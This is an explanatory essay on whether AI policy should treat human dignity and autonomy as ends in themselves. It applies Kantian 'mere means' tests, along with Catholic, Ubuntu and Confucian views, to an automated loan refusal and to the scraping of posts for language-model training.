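# Should AI policy treat human autonomy and dignity as ends in themselves?

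## What it means to treat people as ends

On 19 February 2026 Narendra Modi, the prime minister of India, told an international summit on artificial intelligence (AI) in New Delhi that AI must not reduce human beings to "mere data points or raw material", according to the official English text on PMIndia, the website of the prime minister's office. Modi spoke in Hindi, and the translation in The Sun Daily's *India's Modi calls for accessible and inclusive AI for all* (2026) says that AI has to reach everyone "so that humans don't just become a data point". In an article after the summit, narendramodi.in's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, Modi used the word "never", which makes the idea an absolute prohibition rather than a result to work towards, as it is in The Sun Daily's translation. Moral philosophers have argued over that difference for centuries, and much of the dispute about AI policy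 depends on it.

Because Modi's sentence includes the word "mere", a policy breaks its rule only if it leaves people no standing except as data or material. Without that word, the sentence would condemn almost everything governments do with information. A census and a drug trial both turn people into data points, but hardly anyone thinks a census-taker wrongs the people being counted. Applying the rule therefore requires an account of what other standing people have. According to the best-known account, every person is an end in itself, something whose worth does not depend on its usefulness. AI policy that takes people's interests and standing as its purpose is called "human-centred".

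### The terms

In its modern moral sense, dignity means the equal worth or status said to belong to every person, whatever their usefulness or merit. The word can also mean a composed bearing or a high rank, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity*, it had no settled use in English for anything that all people share until about 1830–1850. An emergency doctor respects a drunk driver's dignity in the moral sense when she gives him the same care as the child he hit. She need not admire him, because dignity in this sense doesn't depend on what he has done.

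Autonomy is a person's capacity to form their own purposes and act on them, and also their claim that others let them do so. A daughter exercises this capacity when she trains as a nurse although her parents wanted her to be a lawyer, and her parents would violate the claim if they hid her application form. Philosophers call this personal autonomy to distinguish it from moral autonomy, the capacity to bind oneself by moral law (*Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003). Dignity and autonomy are linked, since the most common explanation of why people have dignity is that they can govern their own lives.

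A means is anything or anyone that serves somebody's purpose, and people regularly serve as means to one another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*, diners use waiters to get a meal and waiters use diners to get tips, and neither side has a complaint. To treat a person merely as a means is to use them while ignoring their standing as someone with purposes of their own. The encyclopedia's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* compares a taxi driver with a horse. Both can carry a traveller across town, but the driver took up the work for his own reasons and agreed to a fare. A passenger who pays him both uses and respects him, while one who runs off without paying treats him as if he were the horse.

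The German philosopher Immanuel Kant turned the distinction into a rule in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). His Formula of Humanity requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". Kant used "humanity" to mean the capacity to reason and to set and pursue ends, rather than membership of the species.

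For Kant, treating people as ends means first of all accepting limits on how we act. An end is usually a goal to bring about, like losing weight, but people already exist. Kant's idea is closer to the way self-preservation works. People seldom set out to preserve themselves, but their concern for it rules out certain acts, such as picking a fight with a gangster. Kant also wanted people to help one another with their projects.

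Philosophers call this kind of limit a constraint. It forbids treating a person in certain ways, even when doing so would do more good overall. For example, a teacher may not punish an innocent pupil, even knowing that it would quiet the whole class. In the stock philosophical example, a surgeon could save five patients by killing one healthy person for the organs, and Kantians say that she must not.

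### A refused loan and a copied post

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. Software calculates a score from her payment history and other records, and the bank refuses her because the score is below its cut-off, without any employee looking at her application. Suppose also that a man has written in public online for years, including restaurant reviews, gardening advice and a long thread about his father's illness. Without asking him, a company copies his posts, along with those of millions of other people, and uses them to train a language model by repeatedly adjusting it until it predicts such text well.

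It is not clear that anyone has used either of them, though both might complain, in Modi's words, of having become data points. On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person uses another when she intentionally does something to or with the other for a purpose of her own, and intends the other's presence or participation to help achieve it. The second condition excludes cases like that of a concert usher who shoves a spectator aside to reach a child about to fall from a balcony. The usher does something to the spectator for a purpose, but she treats the spectator as an obstacle and would have been happier had the spectator not been there.

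The refused applicant looks more like that spectator than like the waiter. The bank avoids a risk by turning her down, but her participation contributes nothing to that. The earlier borrowers whose records went into building the score have a better claim to have been used. So if the bank wrongs the applicant, it probably doesn't do so by using her. Kant thought that showing contempt for someone is wrong even without using them, because contempt also fails to treat them as an end. Her complaint would have to be of that kind, that the bank treated her as though she had no purposes or explanations worth hearing.

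The writer's case is difficult for a different reason. His posts help to build the model, and the company intends them to. Benefiting from someone is not enough to count as using them, since a runner who enjoys a passing stranger's singing has not used the stranger. But the company also copies and processes the writer's posts. The encyclopedia entry leaves open whether doing something with a person's social media activity, or with their cells in a tissue bank, amounts to doing something with the person. If it does, the rule against using people merely as means applies to the ordinary business of technology companies.

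### When respecting autonomy costs something

A company might ask the writer's permission because it expects people to be happier when they choose for themselves, because asking builds trust, or because a reputation for asking sells subscriptions. A rival might ask because it thinks it has no right to override the writer's own purposes. When asking has little downside, an outsider can't tell the two companies apart. But if half of all writers would refuse, and the model would be noticeably worse without them, the company that asked for the sake of sales would no longer have a reason to ask, while its rival still would.

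Medicine has dealt for longer than AI policy with cases where respecting a person's choice means accepting a serious loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* discusses a Jehovah's Witness, a member of a Christian denomination that rejects blood transfusions, who understands her situation and refuses blood that would save her life. Neither her health nor her future cooperation with her doctors can be the reason for respecting her refusal, since she will die without the blood. Nor can the reason always be that a forced transfusion would spoil the life it saved. Some Witnesses believe that their religion obliges them to refuse, but do not believe that a transfusion against their will would damn them or break their integrity. Forcing blood on them would still clearly breach the rules of consent.

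Loss of trust also fails to fully explain why secretly drugging patients is wrong. If the only thing wrong with it were the damage to public confidence in doctors, using a drug that left no trace would be less wrong, which seems absurd. The explanation also misidentifies who is wronged, since lost confidence harms future patients who avoid hospitals rather than the patient who was drugged.

Suppose likewise that the writer never finds out and that the model never harms him. Happiness and trust then give no reason to ask him, so anyone who still thinks the company should have asked is valuing his autonomy as an end. Someone who sees no need to ask is not necessarily callous. Intuitions about forced medical treatment may depend largely on the special standing of the body, and a gardening post is not part of his body. The closest medical parallel is research on stored tissue, where nobody's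 health is at stake, and there the encyclopedia entry treats the reason for requiring consent as a puzzle.

Someone can value autonomy for its own sake without treating it as a constraint. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century English philosopher, called it "one of the elements of well-being". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on autonomy quotes this phrase to show how autonomy can have worth of its own within a theory that judges everything by results. On Mill's view, autonomy matters even when it brings no further benefit, but enough health, income or other goods can outweigh it. Somebody who wants autonomy to limit AI policy therefore has to defend both the claim that its worth does not depend on its uses and the claim that it cannot be traded for other goods.

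Respect for autonomy also does not mean giving people whatever they choose. A patient who autonomously decides not to wait in line still has no right to the next donor organ. The loan applicant likewise has no right to the bank's money just because her plans depend on it; any claim she has is about how the bank decides.

### Three views of AI policy

On the dignity view, dignity and autonomy are ends in themselves, and they constrain AI policy. On the welfare view, AI policy should be judged by how well people's lives go, and dignity and autonomy matter for what they contribute to that. On the free-choice view, respecting autonomy means letting people decide for themselves how their data and AI are used. Modi's speech included something for each view. In addition to the line about data points, he named "Welfare for all, Happiness for all" as India's benchmark and said that "Data belongs to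 those who generate it".

Utilitarians, like the first camp, think of people as ends. They hold that the right policy is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone's equally, and they reject the charge that they treat anybody as a tool. Chappell (2023), in *The Mere Means Objection*, points out that a utilitarian would give up a good deal, including some of her own interests, to spare one person a burden, and that nobody does this for a mere instrument. For Chappell, all sides accept that people are ends and disagree only about what follows from that. The American philosopher Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is a classic defence of individual rights against the state, also used Kant's language of ends and means to argue for leaving people alone (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*).

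On the dignity view, it matters a great deal what counts as using someone, because the company's conduct may be wrong if it used the man who wrote the text but innocent if it used only the text. A defender of free choice would ask instead whether the company took something that was his to control. On the welfare view, the answers to both questions matter only if they affect who ends up better or worse off.

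They also disagree about consent. Nozick held that people have a right not to be struck and can waive it by agreeing to a boxing match. By the same logic, the writer's agreement to the training settles the matter if he understands what he is agreeing to and is under no pressure. Kant would not have thought agreement alone was enough. His formula covers one's own person, so he thought that people could treat even themselves merely as means, and he tied respect to what a person could rationally agree to, which may be more or less than what they did agree to. For a utilitarian, consent is largely evidence of what is good for people, because they usually know their own interests better than a company or a doctor does. The evidence is weaker when they don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consent describes hypothetical patients who refuse treatments that highly reliable algorithms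 predict they would be glad to have had. Such a prediction is some reason to overrule the patient on the welfare view, while on the free-choice view it can only be offered to the patient as advice.

Another question is whether a better average result can justify what happens to one person. Suppose, with invented figures, that the bank's loan officers used to turn away 60 of every 1,000 applicants who would have repaid, and that the bank turns away 40 when it relies on the score. On the welfare view, the score is an improvement unless it causes harms that the count leaves out. But the woman the bank refused may be one of the 40, and a loan officer might have approved her. Chappell compares people who lose out under a utilitarian policy to a friend who draws the short straw for a chore. The result is bad for him, but the procedure counted him the same as everyone else. Nozick rejected this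 kind of reasoning because he thought society was made up of separate people and was not a single being that accepts a loss now for a larger gain later. On this view, the gains of the 20 extra borrowers do not compensate her.

On the free-choice view, the bank owns the money and may lend it to anyone it likes as long as it deals honestly, so the view, surprisingly, does not support the applicant. Nozick's argument helps the writer more. If he has the right to control his posts, the company is not entitled to take them, even if doing so would improve the model for millions of users.

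On the dignity view, the bank may still have owed the applicant a reason or a hearing, even with 20 fewer mistakes. People who accept the limit disagree about how firm it is. Kant thought the ban on treating people merely as means was absolute. Others think it gives a very strong reason that could be outweighed if, for example, using one person without asking would save a million people from a nuclear attack. Making loan decisions slightly more accurate is far less important than that. A model that helped to cure a common cancer, but was trained on posts that nobody had agreed to share, would be a harder case.

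## The Kantian argument against using people merely as means

Anyone who thinks it is wrong to use people merely as means, even to cure cancer, needs to explain why nobody may trade a person's standing for other goods. Kant's explanation is that people set their own ends.

A spade has worth only because somebody wants to dig. Kant thought people were different because they choose what to pursue and can step back from a desire to ask whether it is worth acting on. Since the spade's worth depends on what people want, he reasoned, their own worth can't depend in the same way on whether somebody has a use for them.

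Kant then divided everything of worth into things with a price, which an equivalent can replace, and things with a dignity, which nothing can replace. He counted skill and diligence at work among the things with a price. So a publisher who replaces a translator with an equally good one has swapped one skill for its equivalent, and this part of Kant's argument gives the translator no grounds for complaint. But a mine owner who skimps on roof supports because new miners cost less than timber treats the miners themselves as replaceable, which does give them grounds for complaint.

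If nothing is equivalent in value to a person, no gain, however large, can make up for treating her as a tool. Kant concluded that we may use people only in ways that work through their own agency.

The argument has gaps. A critic can say that deciding what has value doesn't make people worth more than the things they value, just as deciding what counts as a goal doesn't make a referee worth more than any goal. Also, if one person has no equivalent, neither do the five patients whom a surgeon could save with that person's organs. Somebody could therefore accept everything Kant wrote about dignity and conclude that we should preserve as many irreplaceable beings as possible. To get a constraint on how people may be used, Kantians have to add that dignity governs how we act towards each person and is not a quantity to increase. Dean, in *Glasgow's Conception of Kantian Humanity*, also notes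 that Kant ascribed unconditional worth to a good will as well as to the end in itself. If those are the same thing, people who lack a good will have no dignity, so defenders of equal dignity have to base it on the capacity to set ends, which such people share.

In *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’* (2020), Kleingeld reads the ban on using people merely as means as absolute. She leaves its justification for another article and focuses on what it prohibits, which is itself a difficult question.

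### What "merely" rules out

Kant illustrated using someone merely as a means with the example of a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing he won't. The lender "cannot possibly agree to my way of behaving toward him", Kant wrote, and so does not "himself contain the end of this action". Modern philosophers have used each half of that remark to develop tests for when someone is being used merely as a means, and have found counterexamples to one another's tests. The Kant scholar Henry Allison, whom Kleingeld quotes, thought the formula "seems more like an exhortation than a practical guide".

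On one account, you use someone merely as a means if he cannot share the end you pursue in using him. If "cannot" means logical impossibility, a mugger may not count as using his victim merely as a means, since the victim could, however improbably, already want him to have the $100. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard suggested that people cannot share your end if the way you act keeps them from choosing whether to contribute to it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some young hikers, lost on a mountain, who follow an experienced stranger down and stay out of sight because they are embarrassed. They keep him from choosing whether to help, yet it seems harsh to say that they wronged him.

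On another reading of "cannot", a person cannot share your end if it would be irrational for them to want it. The lender cannot share the borrower's end because the lender needs the money for his own rent and won't give up his flat. In *Treating Others Merely as Means* (2009), the American philosopher Samuel Kerstein challenged this reading with an example from sport. Your opponent in a tennis tournament wants to come first by beating you. You can't rationally share that end while trying to come first yourself, so on this reading she would be using you merely as a means by playing well.

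Onora O'Neill based her test on the lender's inability to agree. She holds that people can consent to being used only if they could stop it by refusing. Deceived people can't, because they don't know what there is to refuse, and a mugger's victim can't, because the mugger will take the wallet anyway. The standard counterexample is a jogger who collapses in a park. She is in no state to refuse resuscitation, so on this test a passer-by who restarts her heart uses her merely as a means. A police officer would likewise use everyone he arrests merely as a means. Fahmy (2022), in *Never Merely as a Means*, thinks these cases are enough to reject the test. On Korsgaard's version, what matters is whether the nature of the act makes consent impossible. Kleingeld worries that this version misses cases it should catch. A very altruistic man could agree to give up his organs and die, so a surgeon who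 takes them without asking would not be using him merely as a means.

The English philosopher Derek Parfit focused on reasons instead of abilities. On his account, you do not use someone merely as a means if you use him only in ways he has sufficient reason to agree to. Suppose a bystander opens a trapdoor under a pedestrian, who falls in front of a train and so saves five people further down the track. Saving five lives is a good reason to agree, even if the pedestrian also has a good reason to refuse. Parfit's account might therefore imply that the bystander does not use the pedestrian merely as a means, which critics take as a sign that the account is seriously flawed.

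Kerstein proposes a hybrid test, under which you use someone merely as a means if it is reasonable for you to believe that he can neither consent to the use nor share your end. The tennis player no longer counts as using her opponent merely as a means, because the opponent could have declined to enter. A man who lies to his sister-in-law to keep his wife's surprise party secret is not doing so either, because the sister-in-law can share his aim even though she can't consent to the lie. Kerstein added an exception for using people who are abusing others, which would cover a victim who escapes by shoving one mugger into another.

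The hybrid test is weak because an action passes if it satisfies either half. If a charity tricks a known supporter into donating, it uses him in a way he couldn't refuse, but for a purpose he shares, so the test doesn't count him as used merely as a means. In *Treating Others Merely as Means*, a reply to Kerstein, Papadaki (2016) argues that the simpler tests withstand his criticisms. For cases like the lost hikers, she asks whether the stranger had a right to choose whether to help them.

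Kleingeld focuses on the reasoning of the user rather than on the person used. On this account, you use someone merely as a means unless, as a matter of moral principle, you make the use conditional on that person's genuine actual consent. The person must understand and consent to that particular use. Kleingeld imagines a genocidal dictator who subjects prisoners to dangerous medical experiments. One prisoner, a convinced utilitarian, agrees to take part, but the dictator still uses him merely as a means because she would have gone ahead without his consent. The same would be true if she picked only volunteers because it amused her, since her reason would not be a moral one. Kant drew a similar distinction in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* between avoiding lying promises for fear of losing one's credit and avoiding them because they are wrong.

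Kleingeld responds to the jogger case by arguing that a rescuer who simply wants to help is not using the jogger at all. Fahmy is unconvinced, since the jogger's presence is plainly necessary to what the rescuer is trying to do. Someone who moves so that a stranger's body keeps the sun out of her eyes also uses him without asking, but it is hard to see what she has done wrong. Or suppose a hypnotist has left a taxi driver unable to refuse any request. *Consent and the Mere Means Principle* argues that, on Kleingeld's test, a passenger who doesn't know this and would happily have found another cab still uses the driver merely as a means, because his agreement is not genuine.

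Fahmy concludes that philosophers have relied too much on consent. On her test, X uses Y merely as a means if using Y violates a duty X owes to Y. Permission removes some duties, such as the duty to stay out of someone's house, but not others. She argues that for Kant, these others include duties not to kill or degrade someone. The woman avoiding the sun violates no duty, so she doesn't use anyone merely as a means. We have to know what we owe people before we can apply the test, so if Fahmy is right, a campaigner who accuses a company of using people merely as means has to show what the company owed them.

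### The tests applied to the applicant and the writer

If we assume for now that the bank uses the woman it refuses and that the company uses the man whose posts it copies, the tests give these results.

| Test | The bank and the applicant | The company and the writer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared ends, judged by what is rational | Passes if its end is to estimate her chance of repaying; fails if its end is to turn away people with her score | Passes if he writes as a hobby; fails if he writes for a living and the model takes his clients |
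| Possible consent (O'Neill) | Passes if she knew that software would score her and could have withdrawn | Fails, since he had no chance to refuse |
| Hybrid (Kerstein) | Passes if she could have withdrawn, whatever its end | Passes for the hobbyist; fails for the professional |
| Consent as a condition (Kleingeld) | Passes if, on principle, it scores only people who knowingly agree | Fails, even if he would gladly have agreed |
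| Breach of duty (Fahmy) | Depends on what the bank owes her | Depends on whether the company owes him control of his posts |

The bank's treatment of the applicant is fairly easy to defend, mostly because she chose to apply. That defence weakens if every lender uses the same software, since she could then withdraw only by giving up on borrowing. The bank's treatment of its earlier borrowers may be harder to defend. They agreed to take out loans, but unless they also agreed to let the bank build a score from their records, the bank fails Kleingeld's test.

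Kerstein's and Kleingeld's tests differ most over a hobby gardener who would have been pleased to help. For Kerstein it matters that he could share the company's aim, but for Kleingeld it matters that the company never asked him, and his goodwill is as irrelevant as that of the dictator's volunteer. He started posting his advice years ago, with no reason to think he was choosing whether to train a language model, which weakens any reply from the company that he could have kept it to himself. Even people who now know may have little choice. Bozenhard (2026) reports in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* that Meta trains AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, and that users in many countries have no practical way to opt out. He adds that many artists can't realistically leave platforms that bring them their audience.

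### Whether using data is using the person

None of this applies to the writer if the company used only his text. Kerstein leaves open whether using information derived from a person counts as using the person, and Kant's own writings contain arguments that it does.

Kant held that someone who uses part of another person's body uses the person. In *Personal Data as a Human Right*, Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues (2026) make a comparable claim about data, which they call "rights-laden emanations of the person". An obvious objection is that something that emanates from a person is not part of the person. Sweeping up hair from a barber's floor, for example, does not use the people it came from. But Alvarez-Pallete and colleagues do not treat all data alike. A single trace means little by itself, and they think the stakes rise as companies combine traces into profiles and then use those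 profiles to make decisions about people.

Kant's remarks on property provide a more direct argument. Right after the false promise example, he named attacks on other people's property as clear cases of using them merely as means. Fahmy imagines a thief who takes a shopping bag from an unlocked car. For Kant, the thief uses the owner even if he never meets her or thinks about her. So the company can't excuse itself by saying that its staff never thought about the writer. It can reply that the writer still has his posts, unlike the owner of the bag, who lost her shopping, and that the comparison assumes he owns the posts in the relevant sense.

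In 1785, when pirate editions of books were circulating, Kant argued in *Of the Injustice of Counterfeiting Books* that publishing a book requires the author's express consent, though he did not base this on ownership. C4SIF's *Kant on Intellectual Property* (2026) explains that he regarded the content of a book as an action, the author's address to the public, and not as a work. Primary Sources on Copyright, a collection of historical documents, likewise reports that he avoided the language of property by treating books as acts. If a man's posts are also actions, it is much harder to use them without also using him. But the comparison with publishing is imperfect, because a publisher claims to pass on what the author has to say, while a language model trained on the writing of a million people isn't presented as speaking for any of them. A company that sold a chatbot writing under this man's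 name would be much closer to the pirate publishers Kant criticized.

Kleingeld makes a good argument on the other side. On her reading, you use a person only if that person serves your end in your own practical reasoning. She describes a woman at a music festival who sits down in the dark on what she takes to be a large bag but is actually a man in a drunken coma. In her own reasoning she is using a bag, though an onlooker might say that she is using him as a seat. An engineer who assembles training data may likewise be thinking only about text. Still, the engineer knows that people wrote it, whereas the woman has made an honest mistake. Fahmy also objects that on this definition many ordinary thieves would not be using their victims.

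Companies' defenders more often point out that a model stores statistical patterns rather than copies, and that human writers learn from one another in the same way. Bozenhard discusses both points. The first is an argument about copyright and doesn't settle the Kantian question, since someone who photographs a stranger's diary to study the handwriting has still used the diary, even if they then delete the photographs. The comparison with human learning is more serious, because a neighbour who learned to prune roses from the man's posts has also extracted a pattern from them, and nobody would say she used him merely as a means.

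Bozenhard reports the philosopher James McIntyre's suggestion that a human reader's freedom of thought outweighs an author's control, and that software has no such freedom. Bozenhard answers that human creators are responsible for what they borrow and can give reasons for it, while an AI model cannot. Both answers explain why we might restrict training and leave readers alone, but neither shows that training uses the author. If the neighbour isn't using the author, her freedom of thought and sense of responsibility are not the reason.

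Suppose that the man's posts are a millionth of the training data. Nobody at the company would notice if they vanished, and any competent gardener's posts would do as well, so in Kant's terms the posts have a price. It is also doubtful that the company intends *his* participation to contribute to anything, which Kerstein's definition of using someone requires.

A thief who skims a cent from each of a million bank accounts could truthfully tell each victim that he didn't need their cent and that they will never miss it. But he needed the cents taken together, and he wronged the people he took them from. So the fact that someone contributed only a little doesn't prove they weren't used. The skimming is wrong, though, because the cents belong to other people, and it is disputed whether the posts belong to the writer in that way. A shopkeeper who counts umbrellas from her window to decide what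 to stock also gets a small contribution from every passer-by, but if she is using them, she doesn't need anyone's permission to do so.

The arguments for "yes" are most convincing when information is used to make decisions about the person it came from. If an insurer reads the man's thread about his father's illness, infers that he may inherit it and raises his premium, it is hard to argue that the insurer is dealing only with text. When a company uses the same thread as one more sample of English, the claim that it uses him is much weaker. He may still have a complaint about fairness or control over his work, but an absolute ban on mere use is a drastic remedy for it.

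### Wrongs that involve no use

Kleingeld gives the example of someone who lets you drown when she could easily save you. She isn't using you for anything, but she still wrongs you, because Kant's formula also requires her to treat you as an end, which for him includes giving some help to people who need it. Corinna Mieth and Jakob Rosenthal, in *Blind Spots*, add the case of malice, where harming someone is the whole purpose of the act, so the victim is not a means to anything further.

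The bank probably wasn't using the refused applicant, so her complaint is better understood as being that it failed to engage with her as an agent. Suppose her record shows three missed payments from a spring she spent in hospital. She could have explained them in a minute, but no one at the bank was there to listen. *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (2023) derives from Kant's formula a requirement to engage with people as agents who choose freely and can decide what is valuable to them, and to assist them when they cannot fully do so. The bank did neither. Better statistics would not answer her complaint, since a score can be accurate, and equally accurate for every group, even if nobody hears the person it concerns. *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems* (Seymour, Binns and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that a system can be fair in some sense and still exploit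 or coerce people.

Kant's duty to help others gives the bank less definite guidance than the ban on mere use would, because it leaves room for judgment about whom to help and how much. It doesn't oblige a bank to lend. A bank that uses only software to show applicants their records and correct mistakes might treat them better than a loan officer who spends thirty seconds on each file.

Some Kantians think the argument should have rested on this wider duty from the start. The American philosopher Allen Wood complains that readers make "far too much" of the words about mere means. Kleingeld replies that Kant himself separated examples of using a person merely as a means from examples of only failing to promote humanity as an end, which would make no sense if the words added nothing. Both can be right about AI policy, since the ban on using people merely as means may have real content and still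 not cover many of the people who complain about automated decisions.

### Whether the fault lies in the act or the attitude

Parfit doubted that treating someone merely as a means is always wrong. Taking "merely" literally, he imagined a gangster who regards the woman selling him coffee as a tool and would treat her in whatever way suited him. If he pays her only because it suits him, he treats her merely as a means, but he does nothing wrong by buying the coffee.

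The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar dispute about a salesman who wants a list of customers from his office manager and threatens to reveal something personal about her. She takes the threat for a clumsy joke and gives him the list because company policy entitles him to it anyway. Some philosophers think he wronged her. Others, following the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, would say that he showed a bad attitude but did nothing wrong. If Scanlon's approach is right in general, the objection to mere use is a criticism of people's character and a poor basis for legislation.

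Kleingeld answers with the example of a man who roams parks hoping to find a collapsed jogger, because he wants to be famous for saving one. When he finds one and restarts her heart, he uses her merely as a means, yet it would be absurd to tell him to stop. Kleingeld therefore judges the outward act separately from the principle behind it. She compares the man with Kant's shopkeeper, who charges children the normal price out of self-interest. His pricing is in line with duty, although his principle is not. The American philosopher Robert Audi takes a broader view of conduct. According to *Means, Ends, and Persons*, a review of his book in Metapsychology, he includes what we do, how we do it, and why.

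Kleingeld's distinction makes Kant consistent, but accepting it means conceding much of what Parfit wanted. If an act can be permissible when the principle behind it is not, the ban on using people merely as means seems to offer little help to a government that can regulate only acts.

Kleingeld's remarks on medical research suggest that a researcher meets the duty by following procedures that make taking part depend on each volunteer's informed agreement. An inspector can check those procedures without knowing what anyone was thinking. In the writer's case, the inspector would ask what happens to the posts of someone who refuses. The company has made its use conditional on consent if it keeps those posts out of the training data, but not if it includes them, however grateful its staff may feel. It might keep them out only because its lawyers insisted, which Kleingeld would not count as acting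 on moral principle, but that probably doesn't matter for regulation.

### From individuals to states and companies

Kant wrote his formula for individual agents, and applying it unchanged to governments would be disastrous. Governments tax people and imprison burglars without first getting their consent. Kant accepted this. Fahmy cites work by the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil showing that Kant allowed officials to use force to enforce the law and to punish criminals. According to *The Dignity-Centric Stack* (2026), he justified this by arguing that coercion respects people as rational agents when it maintains the conditions under which everyone can be free.

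For states, then, the test has to rest on something other than individual consent. Pallikkathayil proposes that one treats a person merely as a means by violating her rights or expressing a denial of her equal standing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Treating Persons as Means*. A census could pass that test, but a secret register of one religious minority probably could not. *The Dignity-Centric Stack* also questions whether existing states are independent enough of powerful data collectors to protect anyone from them. It proposes minimizing the institutional relationships in which people are subject to the will of others without consent that they can withdraw.

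A company can't rely on the state's justification, because nobody has given it the task of securing everyone's freedom. It can hold principles even if it has no mind, because principles in Kant's sense are the general premises on which an agent acts, and companies write theirs down as policies. Even someone who doubts that a company is an agent can hold the people who approve those policies to the ordinary duties of individuals.

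The difficult cases are companies whose power resembles a government's. Alvarez-Pallete and colleagues argue that the largest platforms in effect regulate their users through default settings, rankings and exclusion, without the guarantees of public law. A person who needs such a platform to earn a living can't refuse its terms without serious harm to her livelihood, so her agreement is weak evidence that she freely consents. No parliament has agreed to the terms on her behalf, either.

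## Religious and relational arguments for human dignity

Kant based dignity on the capacity to set ends, so his argument is weakest for people who have lost that capacity. Suppose a nursing home sells video of a woman with advanced dementia to a company that trains care robots. She has few plans that the sale could frustrate, and she can't consent or refuse, yet most people would think the home had wronged her. Kantians can reply, for example, that she belongs to a kind of being that normally sets ends. Many religious and communal traditions don't need such a reply because they don't base dignity on reasoning. They agree with Kant about much of what is wrong with treating people as data, but they give individual consent a smaller role.

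### The argument of *Magnifica Humanitas*

Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, a letter of authoritative Catholic teaching, is about AI. He signed *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity") on 15 May 2026 (Vatican, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026), the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on industrial labour, from which modern Catholic social teaching developed. The Vatican released the new letter ten days later.

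At the launch, Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the Vatican's department for human development, said that human beings "always transcend the sum of their achievements, their data profiles". Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* also reports his reason, that God calls people to a fullness of life found in relationships and in giving themselves to others. Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, the head of the Vatican's doctrine office, added that every human being has infinite dignity and never loses the God-given capacity for love. Fernández, like Kant, appeals to a capacity, but one that illness can't remove, so on his view the woman in the nursing home has the same dignity as the engineers who want the video.

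In the encyclical, Leo warns against measuring a person's worth by efficiency. Kant's distinction between price and dignity supports the same warning, but Leo's account is more specific than Kant's formula about delegated decisions. He argues that a system which excludes people and leaves them no appeal already contradicts their dignity. If he is right, the fault lies in the system, whatever anyone at the bank intended. The woman whose loan the bank refused then need not prove that her score was wrong. She also need not show that the bank used her merely as a means, which was the weak point in her case under Kant's formula.

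Leo's premise does not by itself establish that conclusion. If a person is more than her record, a decision based on the record may miss something important, and an appeal lets her point it out. But a loan officer also sees only a fraction of an applicant's life, and many rules exclude people without appeal and without insulting them. A fifteen-year-old can't appeal against the minimum driving age, though that rule doesn't judge her individually and she will be old enough to drive in a few years. Leo's claim is most convincing when a system judges an individual and withholds something she can't easily get elsewhere, such as disability benefits.

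Even then, a formal right of appeal may be of little use in practice. An article in ITWeb, a South African technology publication, points out that people with more resources are better at getting past an automated service to reach a human. On Leo's principle, a benefits office would still be open to objection if only persistent people could get through to its appeals line.

Leo also wants the people affected by AI to take part in decisions about it, and he wants societies to manage data as a shared good. The second idea resembles an older Catholic teaching that the goods of the earth are meant for everyone. That teaching accepts private property but denies that owners may do whatever they like with it.

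### Ubuntu and Confucian ethics

Czerny's remark about relationships would be familiar to followers of Ubuntu, a sub-Saharan African philosophy often summed up as "a person is a person through other persons". Sabelo Mhlambi applies Ubuntu to AI governance in *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), arguing that AI developers have relied on a Western view of personhood as rationality. According to Wright's *Research summary* (2020), Mhlambi's alternative defines people as persons by how they try to build up their relations with others. Mhlambi concludes that the harms of automated decisions are fundamentally violations of this relational personhood. On this view, the bank's refusal can affect the woman's relationships as well as her plans, since she may need the loan to keep her brother employed or to stay in the town where her parents live.

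Ugar's *Towards a Human-Centred Approach to Data Extraction* adopts a more exact version from the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who divides communal relationship into identity and solidarity. People identify with others when they think of themselves as "we", take pride or feel shame in what the group does, and adjust their own goals so that others can reach theirs. They show solidarity when they act for others' good out of sympathy. Metz thinks each needs the other, because "identity without solidarity is hard-hearted and solidarity without identity is intrusive". A social network that calls its users a community while selling their records to debt collectors is an example of identity without solidarity. An example of solidarity without identity is a ministry that sincerely hopes to help villagers but installs health monitors in their homes without talking to them.

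For Metz, dignity comes from the capacity to take part in such relationships and does not depend on anyone's merits. He keeps Kant's equality but bases it on a different capacity, so he also keeps some of Kant's difficulty with people who lack the required capacity. On Ugar's account, beings that can both relate to others and be related to have full moral status, while beings that can only be related to have partial status, which comes in degrees. Many people with advanced dementia still return affection, so fewer of them fall short of Metz's standard than of Kant's. But if the woman in the nursing home no longer responds to anyone, Metz's theory seems to imply that she has a lower moral status than her nurses, which the Catholic view rules out.

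Ugar's complaint about data companies is close to Modi's line about raw material. Ugar borrows the German philosopher Martin Heidegger's term *Bestand*, or "standing reserve", for things that people see only as stock awaiting use. He argues that colonial powers saw both land and its inhabitants that way, and that companies now treat human experience as an ownerless resource, there to be collected. He also claims that because data represents a person, selling the data means selling the person. That inference is too quick, because a shop can sell a postcard that represents a street musician without selling the musician.

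Confucian ethics also begins with relationships. Qin and Nordin, in *Relationality and rationality in Confucian and Western traditions of thought*, use the contrast with Western rationality to explain differences between schools of international relations theory. The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. For example, the Chinese philosopher Mencius (fourth century BCE) observed that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, before thinking of reward or reputation. He took this compassion, which he thought everyone shared, as the beginning of morality. He also taught that all people have something noble in themselves, unlike the rank that a lord can give and take away. He said that the sages would not have killed one innocent person to gain an empire, which is a constraint in the full sense, reached without Kant's theory of rational agency.

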